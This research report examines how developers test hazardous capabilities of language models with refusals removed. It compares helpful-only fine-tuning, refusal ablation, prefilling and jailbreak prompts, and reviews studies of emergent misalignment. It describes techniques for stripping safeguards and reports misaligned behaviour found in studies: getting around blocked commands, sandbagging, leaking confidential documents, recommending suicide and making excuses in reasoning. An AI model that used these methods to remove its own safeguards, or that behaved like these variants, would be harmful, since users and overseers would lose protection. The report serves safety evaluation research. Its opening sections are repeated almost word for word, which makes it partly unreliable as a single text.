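# Narrower Alternatives to Helpful-Only Fine-Tuning for Testing Hazardous Capabilities

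## Why test a model with its refusals removed, and why not simply train a helpful-only version?

A developer first trains a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, and then trains it to behave as an assistant. In this second stage, called post-training, the developer gives the model examples of good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and rewards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Some of the training requests are harmful, and the developer rewards the model for refusing them. This teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but it isn't meant to delete what the model learned earlier about viruses or software flaws.

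Developers also want to know what the model could do for somebody who got past the refusals. They therefore run dangerous capability evaluations, which test how far a model could help a person cause serious harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Some are question sets with an answer key. Others are long tasks that the model carries out with software tools, or sessions in which human experts work with the model and rate its help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, uses two thresholds in biology. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. The result affects how strong the safeguards must be, so capability elicitation, the work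 of getting a model to show the most it can do, matters a great deal. Without it, a low score might reflect unwillingness rather than inability.

### What a refusal hides

One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge acquired in a laboratory. The threshold is 80%, a consensus score for experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%. When OpenAI counted all refusals and cautious, incomplete answers as successes, the score rose to 90.00%. Astra is therefore well below or well above the experts, depending on what one assumes about the questions it did not fully answer.

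A little arithmetic makes the problem plain. Call the share of requests that the model attempts its compliance rate, *c*, and the share of those attempts that succeed its competence given compliance, *a*. The raw score is then

*S* = *c* × *a*

If the model had attempted every question, its score would have been between *S*, if it got all the refused questions wrong, and *S* + (1 − *c*), if it got them all right. If the answers that OpenAI re-marked were all refusals, *c* is about 73% and *a* is about 86%. On OpenAI's three other tests at the High level, the same adjustment moved the score by between 4 and 15 points but never moved it across the threshold.

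Dropping the refused questions and reporting *a* measures ability on only the milder part of the test, because the refused questions are presumably the ones that look most like weapons work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, reported results this way for some of its own tests of Astra. It met an extreme case with Claude Opus 4, an older model from the developer Anthropic, which refused over half of a test on molecular biology methods. On the questions it did answer, Opus 4 beat an OpenAI pre-release model that refused nothing and scored 56.2%. We can't tell from the score alone whether Opus 4 was better at biology or had answered easier questions.

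Partial answers make the counting harder. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a form of training based on whether the output is safe rather than whether the user has bad intentions. A model trained this way may give an accurate answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. A grader who is not looking for the omission will mark the answer as a poor attempt.

### Why the hidden ability matters

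*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers need to test a model both with and without its refusals. An attacker who uses the released model runs into its refusals too, but tests of that model give only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do, because new ways around refusals keep appearing and nobody can try them all in advance. Adversaries may also remove the refusals through a fine-tuning service, or steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. If the developer has published the weights, adversaries can download them.

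When a model refuses every dangerous request, a tester who sees only the refusals cannot tell whether it has dangerous capabilities. According to Bowen and colleagues' analysis, a model with no such capabilities is likely safe even for open release, since it stays harmless if someone removes the refusals. A model with many may be fit for a restricted, monitored service, but publishing its weights would be clearly unsafe.

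### From switching off filters to the helpful-only model

Some refusals come from separate classifiers rather than the model. Developers often use these classifiers to screen requests and answers, returning a stock reply when one is flagged. Switching the classifiers off does not change the model, and it is an obvious first step in testing. SecureBio, for example, ran its capability tests of Astra with OpenAI's production classifiers off.

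This step does not go far enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted users with some of those safeguards relaxed. Even so, Anthropic found that refusals could lower scores in expert red teaming (attempts by specialists to get dangerous help), uplift trials (which measure how much the model improves people's performance) and some of its automated biology tests. Those refusals came from the weights, so they could not be switched off.

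The usual remedy is a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. Bowen and colleagues point out that a finished assistant from before the safety training may not exist. Developers may post-train a model for several objectives at once, including refusal, so that it learns to refuse while it is still learning to be an assistant. A copy from before all post-training would lack the refusals, but also much of the skill at following instructions and completing long tasks that evaluators want to measure. Someone therefore has to make the helpful-only model deliberately, either by repeating the post-training without the part that teaches refusal or by training the safety-trained model further until it complies.

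OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using helpful-only models in September 2026. OpenAI ran its High-level biology tests on the ordinary Astra, with the adjustment for refusals, and brought in a helpful-only version for Critical-level tests in areas where it deliberately trains its models to refuse. That version did not do uniformly better:

| OpenAI's Critical-level test | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Threshold |
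| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of mutations on a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into mammalian cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Joint evolution of a bacterial virus and a plasmid (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Differences this small may be noise. Predicting numbers from laboratory data does not look much like a harmful request, so my best guess is that there were few refusals to remove.

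## Why test a model with its refusals removed, and why not simply train a helpful-only version?

The developer of a large language model first trains it to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage. The developer then trains it to behave as an assistant. In this second stage, called post-training, the developer gives the model examples of good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Some of the training requests are harmful, and the developer rewards the model for refusing them, so it learns to refuse. This training changes how the model responds to requests, but it does not aim to delete what the model learned earlier about viruses or software flaws.

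Developers also want to know what the model could do for somebody who got past the refusals. To find out, they run dangerous capability evaluations, which test how far a model could help a person cause serious harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Some are question sets with an answer key. Others are long tasks that the model does with software tools, or sessions in which human experts work with the model and rate its help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, uses two thresholds in biology. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. Because the result affects how strong the safeguards must be, developers need capability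 elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Otherwise, a low score might reflect unwillingness rather than inability.

### What a refusal hides

One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting and tacit laboratory knowledge. The threshold is 80%, a consensus score for experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, but when OpenAI counted all refusals and cautious, incomplete answers as successes, the score rose to 90.00%. Astra is therefore well below or well above the expert threshold, depending on what one assumes about the questions it did not fully answer.

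A little arithmetic makes the problem plain. Call the share of requests that the model attempts its compliance rate, *c*, and the share of those attempts that succeed its competence given compliance, *a*. The raw score is then

*S* = *c* × *a*

If the model had attempted every question, its score would have been between *S* (if it got every refused question wrong) and *S* + (1 − *c*) (if it got them all right). If the answers that OpenAI re-marked were all refusals, *c* is about 73% and *a* is about 86%. On OpenAI's three other tests at the High level, the same adjustment moved the score by 4 to 15 points but left it on the same side of the threshold.

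Dropping the refused questions and reporting *a* measures ability on the milder part of the test, because the refused questions are presumably the ones that look most like weapons work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, reported *a* for some of its own tests of Astra. It saw an extreme case with Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model that refused over half of a test on molecular biology methods. On the questions it did answer, Opus 4 scored higher than an OpenAI pre-release model that refused nothing and scored 56.2%. Opus 4 may have been better at biology or may have answered the easier questions, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

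Partial answers make refusals harder to count. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a form of training that focuses on whether the output is safe rather than on a yes-or-no judgment of the user's intent. A model trained this way may give an accurate answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a grader who isn't looking for this will mark the answer as a poor attempt.

### Why the hidden ability matters

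Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers need to test a model both with and without its refusals. An attacker who uses the released model runs into its refusals, but tests of that model give only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do, because new ways around refusals keep appearing and nobody can try them all in advance. Adversaries may also remove the refusals through a fine-tuning service, or steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. If the developer has published the weights, adversaries can download them.

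When a model refuses every dangerous request, a tester who sees only the refusals cannot tell whether it has dangerous capabilities. Bowen and colleagues argue that a model without such capabilities is likely safe even for open release, since it stays harmless if someone removes the refusals. A model with many of them may be fit for a restricted service, but publishing its weights would be clearly unsafe.

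### From switching off filters to the helpful-only model

Some refusals come from separate classifiers that developers often run alongside the model. These screen requests and answers, and return a stock reply when they flag one. Switching them off does not change the model and is an obvious first step in testing. SecureBio, for example, tested Astra's capabilities with OpenAI's production classifiers off.

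Relaxing an outside filter is not enough, because it does not affect refusals that training has put into the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted users with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic still found that refusals were liable to lower scores in expert red teaming (attempts by specialists to get dangerous help), uplift trials (which measure how much the model improves people's performance) and some of its automated biology tests.

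The usual remedy is a helpful-only model, one that its developer has trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. Bowen and colleagues point out that there may be no earlier copy of the model that is a finished assistant but does not yet refuse, because developers may post-train for several objectives at once, including refusal. A copy from before all post-training would lack the refusals, but also much of the skill at following instructions that evaluators need. Someone therefore has to make the helpful-only model on purpose, either by repeating the post-training without the part that teaches refusal or by training the safety-trained model further until it complies.

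OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using helpful-only models in September 2026. OpenAI ran its High-level biology tests on the ordinary Astra, with the adjustment for refusals, and brought in a helpful-only version for Critical-level tests, many of which touch areas where it deliberately trains its models to refuse. That version did not do uniformly better:

| Critical-level test | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Threshold |
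| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of mutations on a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Joint evolution of a bacterial virus and a plasmid (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Differences this small may be noise. Another possible explanation is that there were few refusals to remove, because predicting numbers from laboratory data does not look much like a harmful request.

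Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, a copy saved during training, for the human-run tests and for several scores on known biological weapons. It used the final model for the automated tests on novel ones. A summary elsewhere in the same card lists the final snapshot for everything, but the detailed account is probably right. The helpful-only snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic also noted that some of the model's flaws, such as over-optimistic plans and dose figures that turned out to be guesses, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. This matters more here than the remaining refusals, because bad calibration has nothing to do with refusing.

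Anthropic's test of whether a model could plan and run a covert influence campaign shows the benefit of a helpful-only version most clearly. In July 2026 the fully trained Claude Opus 5 kept refusing, so the test could not measure its skill. Testing the helpful-only version showed that the model was well below the level an autonomous campaign would need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, on the same kind of test, "a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training" did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

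"Reduced" is a vague word, and similar wording has drawn criticism before. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues complained that Anthropic's term "low-refusal" didn't specify how often the models still refused, and that Meta had described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" even though the models in them still refused requests. Anthropic has at least said it had another Claude model grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only snapshot, for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. The blogger thezvi quotes this description in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

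### What else the training might change

Developers train models to refuse misuse, but they also train for the rest of a model's good conduct, such as honesty, staying within instructions and not seeking power. This report calls the rest "broader alignment". A model can have broader alignment and still help with a dangerous request, or it can refuse the request and lie about something else.

OpenAI tests this side of Astra separately. In one evaluation, a second model blocks a risky command, and the evaluators check whether the tested model tries to get around the block. Astra never tried, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. In another, the obstacle is a warning or an access error in a simulated workplace. Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. These figures describe the safety-trained models and may not carry over to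 a version trained to accept every harmful request.

Training a helpful-only version may cause emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave broadly, including in situations its training did not cover. Harmful-compliance data, meaning training examples in which a harmful request receives a compliant answer, might have this effect, but only experiments can show how often. If it does, evaluators may end up measuring a different model from the one they set out to test. For instance, they could not be sure whether a poor result came from inability or from sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability.

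Access is another difficulty, because a helpful-only model normally has to come from the developer. Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards in place, possibly because they could get nothing else. SecureBio's work on a helpful-only Astra shows that developers can choose to share such models.

### Four narrower interventions

The alternatives to helpful-only fine-tuning try to remove refusals with a smaller change. Each starts from the original safety-trained model and makes it refuse less by altering its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text) or only its input.

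| Intervention | What it changes | Access it needs | Does the change persist after the test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful-compliance answers | Weights | The weights, or a fine-tuning service that accepts the data | Yes, in the fine-tuned copy |
| Refusal ablation | Activations during the run, or the weights | The weights, with software that can edit the model's internals | No for an edit to activations; yes for an edit to weights |
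| Prefilling | Input: the first words of the model's answer | The weights, or an interface that lets the caller begin the answer | No |
| Jailbreak prompt | Input: the request itself | Ordinary chat or programming access | No |

Fine-tuning here means the same kind of training that can produce a helpful-only model, but on a much smaller scale. Refusal ablation removes a direction in the model's activations, called the refusal direction, which suppresses refusals in many models. Practitioners often call it abliteration when the edit is made permanent in the weights. In prefilling, the evaluator writes the opening of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. A jailbreak prompt is designed to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a fictional story.

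Attackers use several of these routes too, so testing with them also gives some idea of what a real attacker could obtain. The requirements in the access column are easier to meet than they may look. Fine-tuning services typically screen customers' data, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got past the screening. Bowen and colleagues also reported in 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 with no restriction on the data.

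Each method's value as a substitute depends on two criteria. One is how much capability it exposes, and compliance alone is a poor guide to that. For example, a variant that attempted all 60 laboratory questions but got only 63% right would have the same raw score as the original Astra, which refused about a quarter of them, because wrong answers would have replaced the refusals.

The other criterion is how much of the model's broader alignment survives. Evaluators can measure this by giving the original and the variant the same tests of honesty and restraint, with no harmful requests, and looking for off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour that the intervention was not meant to cause. The comparison is with the original model, not a perfect one, so a variant of GPT-5.6 Sol that tried to get round the blocked command in 5% of runs would be no worse than its original on that test,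 while a variant of Astra that did so equally often would be worse than its original.

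## Does fine-tuning on harmful-compliance answers stay narrow?

The most direct of the four alternatives is supervised fine-tuning on a small set of harmful-compliance data. If *x* is a harmful request and *y* is its compliant answer, a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), the training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ₋₁*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given the request and the tokens before it. The loss falls whenever the model makes the written answer more probable. It does not depend on why the model would answer that way, or on how it responds to requests outside the data.

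A model could therefore reproduce the compliant answers because it has learned to answer this kind of request, to obey everyone, or to play a harmful character. All three lead to the same answers on the training examples but to different behavior elsewhere. A model that had only learned to answer this kind of request would stay honest and keep within its instructions the rest of the time. A model that obeyed everyone might send out a confidential file because an email told it to. A model playing a harmful character might mislead a user who had asked for nothing bad.

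Fine-tuning can teach a model a broader behavior than its trainers intended. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the model confirmed it when asked. The model got better at these problems and at a related operation that wasn't in the data. It also began to confirm wrong answers, even on problems it solved correctly when asked directly. This happened most in mathematics, and less with capital cities and medicine. Because no training example included a wrong answer from the user, the data fit "always agree" as well as "agree when the user is right".

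### What training on bad advice does

Much of the evidence on how far harmful fine-tuning generalizes comes from training models on bad advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI experiments in which GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and others on secure or insecure code.

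To see what else had changed, the researchers gave each copy 44 prompts, most of them far from its training domain. One asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the answers. It counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only expressed a wish for more power.

Fine-tuning on every set of wrong advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct advice did not. A copy fine-tuned on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ten quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and insecure code caused less than wrong advice did.

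Wang and colleagues attribute the broader misalignment to the many kinds of character a model learns from its original training text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character reduces the loss by making the wrong answers more probable, but it also makes the character's other behavior more probable. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task, and how that person might behave elsewhere. As evidence, the researchers found patterns in GPT-4o's activations that correspond to such characters, and artificially strengthening these patterns made the model give misaligned answers. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that training on bad advice also weakens patterns linked to the usual assistant character, and that restoring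 one of them brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models tested.

OpenAI also ran the experiment on a helpful-only GPT-4o. Its developers had filtered harmful requests and refusals out of the post-training data, then rewarded the model for answering every query. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version.

Before it was trained on any bad advice, the helpful-only model already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. In about half of these, a user had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their life and the model recommended suicide. Most of the rest were insults or reckless instructions that nobody had requested. Wang and colleagues think this probably came from the helpful-only training, which included offering cruel insults and giving instructions for self-harm. The model had carried some of what it learned to say on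 request into conversations where nobody requested it, though it was not generally malicious.

When the researchers fine-tuned the helpful-only model further on ordinary human-written data, its misalignment rose to as much as three times the starting level, still mostly on the same few topics. An evaluator who trains a helpful-only model further, perhaps to improve its skill at a task, could therefore make it more misaligned, even if the new data is unrelated to the problem.

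Supervised fine-tuning gives the model complete answers to copy, so it might simply be copying the attitude of whoever wrote them. Reinforcement learning gives the model much less to copy, because it writes its own answers and receives only a score. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before answering, for bad health, legal or car advice or for insecure code, and it also became misaligned. The effect was substantially stronger in a helpful-only o3-mini, even though that model still refused requests in some areas. The starting model had made little difference in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers guess that it matters more when the model learns from answers it produced itself. If so, that would be a reason to avoid reinforcement learning on top of a helpful-only model.

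Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues found the effect in open models with as few as half a billion parameters. Models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent, and a very small addition to one part of a model's weights could be enough to cause the effect.

This broad misalignment can still be uneven across topics. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before fine-tuning, the model had given aligned answers more than 95% of the time. Afterwards, misaligned answers were generally most frequent on questions about safety and harm, which are closest to the training data, and less frequent on questions about everyday relationships and the model's view of the world.

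Some of the change would have followed from any fine-tuning. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports an overall deception rate of 34.46 for models fine-tuned on severely wrong medical answers and 22.16 for models fine-tuned on normal ones. Only the difference, about 12 points, is attributable to the wrong advice. For one form of deception, which the paper calls strategic, the rates were 43.18 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 23.68 after fine-tuning on normal code.

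*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as the difference between a copy of a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. It cites Rim and colleagues, who found that benign fine-tuning alone raised harmful responses by 6.51% in one class of models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues for the same kind of control, along with a test of ability, so that researchers do not mistake a loss of competence for malice.

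### Obeying a bad user and deceiving a good one

The bad-advice results may not predict what happens with harmful-compliance data. Both kinds of data contain harmful answers, but the model treats the user differently in each. A user who asks how to look after a car and gets dangerous advice has asked in good faith and been betrayed. When a user asks for help with a crime and the model provides it, other people may suffer, but the model has not deceived the user.

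If the character account is right, this difference should matter. Someone who gives disguised bad advice is a liar and probably wishes the user ill, but someone who helps with anything might be an unscrupulous professional or just very obedient, and could be perfectly honest with the client. Harmful-compliance training would then leave the model's honesty towards the user largely intact, and the damage would show up when someone gives it a bad instruction. The bad-advice studies would overstate the risk of dishonesty. They would also provide little evidence about the risk of obeying bad instructions, because most of their test prompts contain none.

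Alternatively, models may not draw this distinction and may associate both kinds of answer with a bad assistant. In that case, fine-tuning on even a small set of compliant answers could produce a variant that lies or sandbags.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) come close to separating these possibilities in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that the user had explicitly asked for, giving a legitimate reason such as teaching a class. The model was almost never misaligned on the usual test questions. OpenAI's researchers had found misalignment after training on insecure code that nobody asked for, so the request evidently has a large effect on what the model learns.

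It did not remove the problem completely. Dubiński and colleagues then put the same test questions inside a classroom framing like the one in the training data, with a note that the purpose was legitimate. Misaligned answers rose to 7.1% on average, and much higher on some questions. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the framing, so the framing alone did not cause the rise. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with only 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

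This is still not harmful compliance, because the teacher in the training data means no harm. Few of the studies found so far train models on harmful compliance itself and then measure unrelated behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) come closest in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They used reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, rewarding it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalising it for answering the same requests in plain form. They did the same to copies first trained to follow a written constitution that included a rule against causing harm.

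The training worked: the original model's rate of harmful answers to new requests in the mathematical form rose from 8% to 82%. Its side effects were mixed:

- Egregious misalignment, the kind that appears after bad advice, stayed at or below 0.5% in every model.
- Harmful actions became more common in every model in simulated workplace tasks. One model, for example, forwarded confidential documents to an outside address that had asked for them.
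- Lying on an honesty benchmark rose in the original gpt-oss-20b, but barely rose in the copies with a constitution.

As a control for the workplace result, Khursheed and colleagues trained constitution-following models in much the same way but replaced the harmful requests with benign ones. The rate of harmful actions was 6 to 11 points lower than in the models trained on harmful requests. At least part of the increase therefore came from rewarding harmful compliance rather than from extra training in general.

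The leaked documents look like excessive obedience, as the comparison with an unscrupulous professional would predict, but the extra lying fits that comparison less well. After the training, the original model's written reasoning included an argument that its rules did not apply before 34% of its harmful answers, compared with 92% for the copies with a constitution. The original model's reasoning often treated the request as just an optimisation problem. The same reward can apparently train one model not to raise the question of harm and another to produce excuses, and an evaluator who counted only compliant answers would miss the difference.

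Khursheed and colleagues probably limited the damage by punishing compliance outside the mathematical form, which encouraged the model to comply only with requests in that form. An evaluator who wants answers to every harmful request would not do that. They also used one fairly small model, and reinforcement learning instead of example answers. Still, both their result and the 7% from OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o suggest that training a model to comply has specific side effects, some of them serious, but does not cause the broad misalignment that training on bad advice produces. These are only two cases, and both models are weaker than the ones developers now test for dangerous capabilities.

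### Training on one hazard at a time

An evaluator who wants to test only cybersecurity could use only cybersecurity requests in the training data. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tried this on two open models of about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some copies on compliant answers to cybersecurity requests and others on compliant answers to a broader category that they called safety. They then measured how often each copy refused across seven domains. These are some of the results for the Mistral model, where a higher score means more refusals:

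| Domain of the test | Original | Cybersecurity fine-tuning | Safety fine-tuning | Safety fine-tuning with refusals mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 7.5 | 17 | 99 |
| Safety | 94 | 75 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 90.5 | 45 | 96 |
| Privacy | 28 | 25.5 | 17 | 43 |

Fine-tuning on compliant answers to cybersecurity requests removed most cybersecurity refusals and had a modest effect on refusals in other domains. Fine-tuning on compliant answers to safety requests spread much further, and removed more than half of the refusals on bias. Mushtaq and colleagues found a likely reason in the original model's activations, where safety requests overlapped with requests from nearly every other domain, while cybersecurity requests mostly resembled safety ones. A hazard whose requests are well separated from those in other domains may therefore be easier to train on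 without side effects than a broad category. They also tried reducing the probability of the model's own refusals without supplying compliant answers, and this too reduced refusals outside the target domain.

Mushtaq and colleagues call this spread emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals. In this report's terms, answering questions about another hazard does not count as a loss of broader alignment, and it might even be convenient for a dangerous capability test. The study did not test whether the variant became less honest or more inclined to seek power, so the idea that fine-tuning on data about one hazard protects broader alignment is plausible but mostly untested.

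They do show that the source of the answers can matter. For the safety training, they took the compliant answers from a different, small language model. After training on those answers, their second model, from the Qwen family, fell from 71.7 to 65.5 on a general knowledge exam. When they only suppressed its refusals, it scored 71.5. Imitating a weaker model is a plausible cause of the loss, although the experiment does not isolate it. An evaluator can hardly treat a low test score as a model's best performance if training has taught it to imitate a weaker one.

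### Mixing in ordinary data

Another way to limit the effect of fine-tuning is to include examples of the behaviour that should stay the same. For the last column of the table, Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals from the other domains and some benign requests. This restored the Mistral model's refusals on bias almost completely and pushed those on cybersecurity well above their original level. In the Qwen model, cybersecurity refusals recovered only from 5 to 75, compared with 93 originally.

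Adding ordinary data is less reliable at preventing the broader kind of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the training set, they found misalignment with 25% wrong answers in health, but only mild misalignment with 75% insecure answers in code, so these results don't establish a single safe proportion. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on harmful medical advice together with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. They wanted a model that misbehaved only on medical questions, which is close to what an evaluator wants from a variant. The extra examples made general alignment slightly worse. Giving them much more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned the medical behaviour less well.

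Dubiński and colleagues found a less visible failure when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat. With as much as 90% insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to ordinary test questions less than 0.4% and 2.1% of the time, respectively. When the models were told to format their answers as Python code, those rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%, and even models trained with only 20% insecure code reached 22.3% and 31.2%. The chat data had taught the models to behave well in chat, but they remained misaligned in settings that resembled the insecure code.

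Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. It is a particular problem for dangerous capability tests because an evaluator trains the variant on harmful requests and then uses it to answer harmful requests, so the test itself may trigger any conditional misalignment the training caused. A check that uses only friendly, unrelated questions could miss it.

Adding the ordinary data afterwards has a milder form of the same weakness. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on correct answers. With 120 examples of secure code, misalignment fell to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. Their GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the coding format, about ten times as often as without that format.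 That rate may be low enough for many tests. Ordinary assistant data that includes refusals could also teach the variant to refuse again, which was not a concern in these experiments.

### Penalising distance from the original model

Instead of adding example answers, evaluators can penalise the variant for drifting away from the original. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same possible outputs. If the models give output *y* the probabilities *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*), it is

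*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log (*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

This divergence is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they differ more. Training then minimises *L* + *λD*, where *L* is the loss on the harmful-compliance answers, *D* is the average divergence on a separate set of alignment prompts, and *λ* sets the weight on drift. This penalises the model for changing its behaviour on the alignment prompts but not on the harmful requests.

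Azarbal and colleagues compared seven methods of keeping fine-tuning narrow, and the penalty was among the best. In the medical experiment, it used the same roughly 300 alignment examples that had failed as ordinary training data. For a given amount of the intended medical behaviour, it preserved more of the model's general alignment than every other method except one that trained on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, which did comparably well. Training for longer with the penalty improved the result. With every method, the more firmly the researchers held the model to its old behaviour, the less of the new behaviour it learned.

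The penalty preserves the original model's behavior on the subjects the alignment prompts cover, and sometimes on little else. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers tried to stop the model from agreeing with mistakes by using examples about different subjects. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped it from confirming wrong greatest common divisors. For a harmful-compliance variant, the prompts closest to the training data are other harmful requests, which the original model refuses. Making the variant match the original on those prompts would preserve the refusals that the evaluator is trying to remove. The alignment prompts would have to be close to the hazardous subject without asking for anything harmful. They could be honest questions about the same science, for example, or tasks in which the model could exceed its instructions. None of these experiments tested such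 a set.

### Asking for the behaviour in the training prompt

In inoculation prompting (Wichers et al., *Inoculation Prompting*, 2025), the trainer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leaves the instruction out when using the model. If the data contains code that cheats on its tests, for instance, the instruction is to write code that cheats. Because the instruction already accounts for the cheating, training does less to make the model cheat by default.

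Inoculation prompting often keeps the effects of training narrow by default. Tan and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code with a prompt saying they were malicious and evil. The models very rarely showed the wider misalignment under ordinary prompts. But it returned when a prompt told the model it was evil or mentioned writing code, even secure code. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from similar models with prompts that asked for nothing bad, such as an instruction to be honest and direct, while the same prompts had no such effect on the original model.

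Misalignment seems to spread less when the training answers match the model's own habits. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the false answers, the trained model later gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time under the training prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and similarly worded prompts no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced misalignment. Neither change eliminated it, and self-written answers did not help a Qwen model in the same way.

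Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that best produces the unwanted behaviour before any training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to produce bad advice or broader misalignment, perhaps because the original models were rejecting harmful requests. Wichers and colleagues' advice is therefore circular for harmful-compliance evaluators, who fine-tune because the model refuses. If they had an instruction that reliably got it to comply, they would already have a jailbreak prompt and might not need to train at all.

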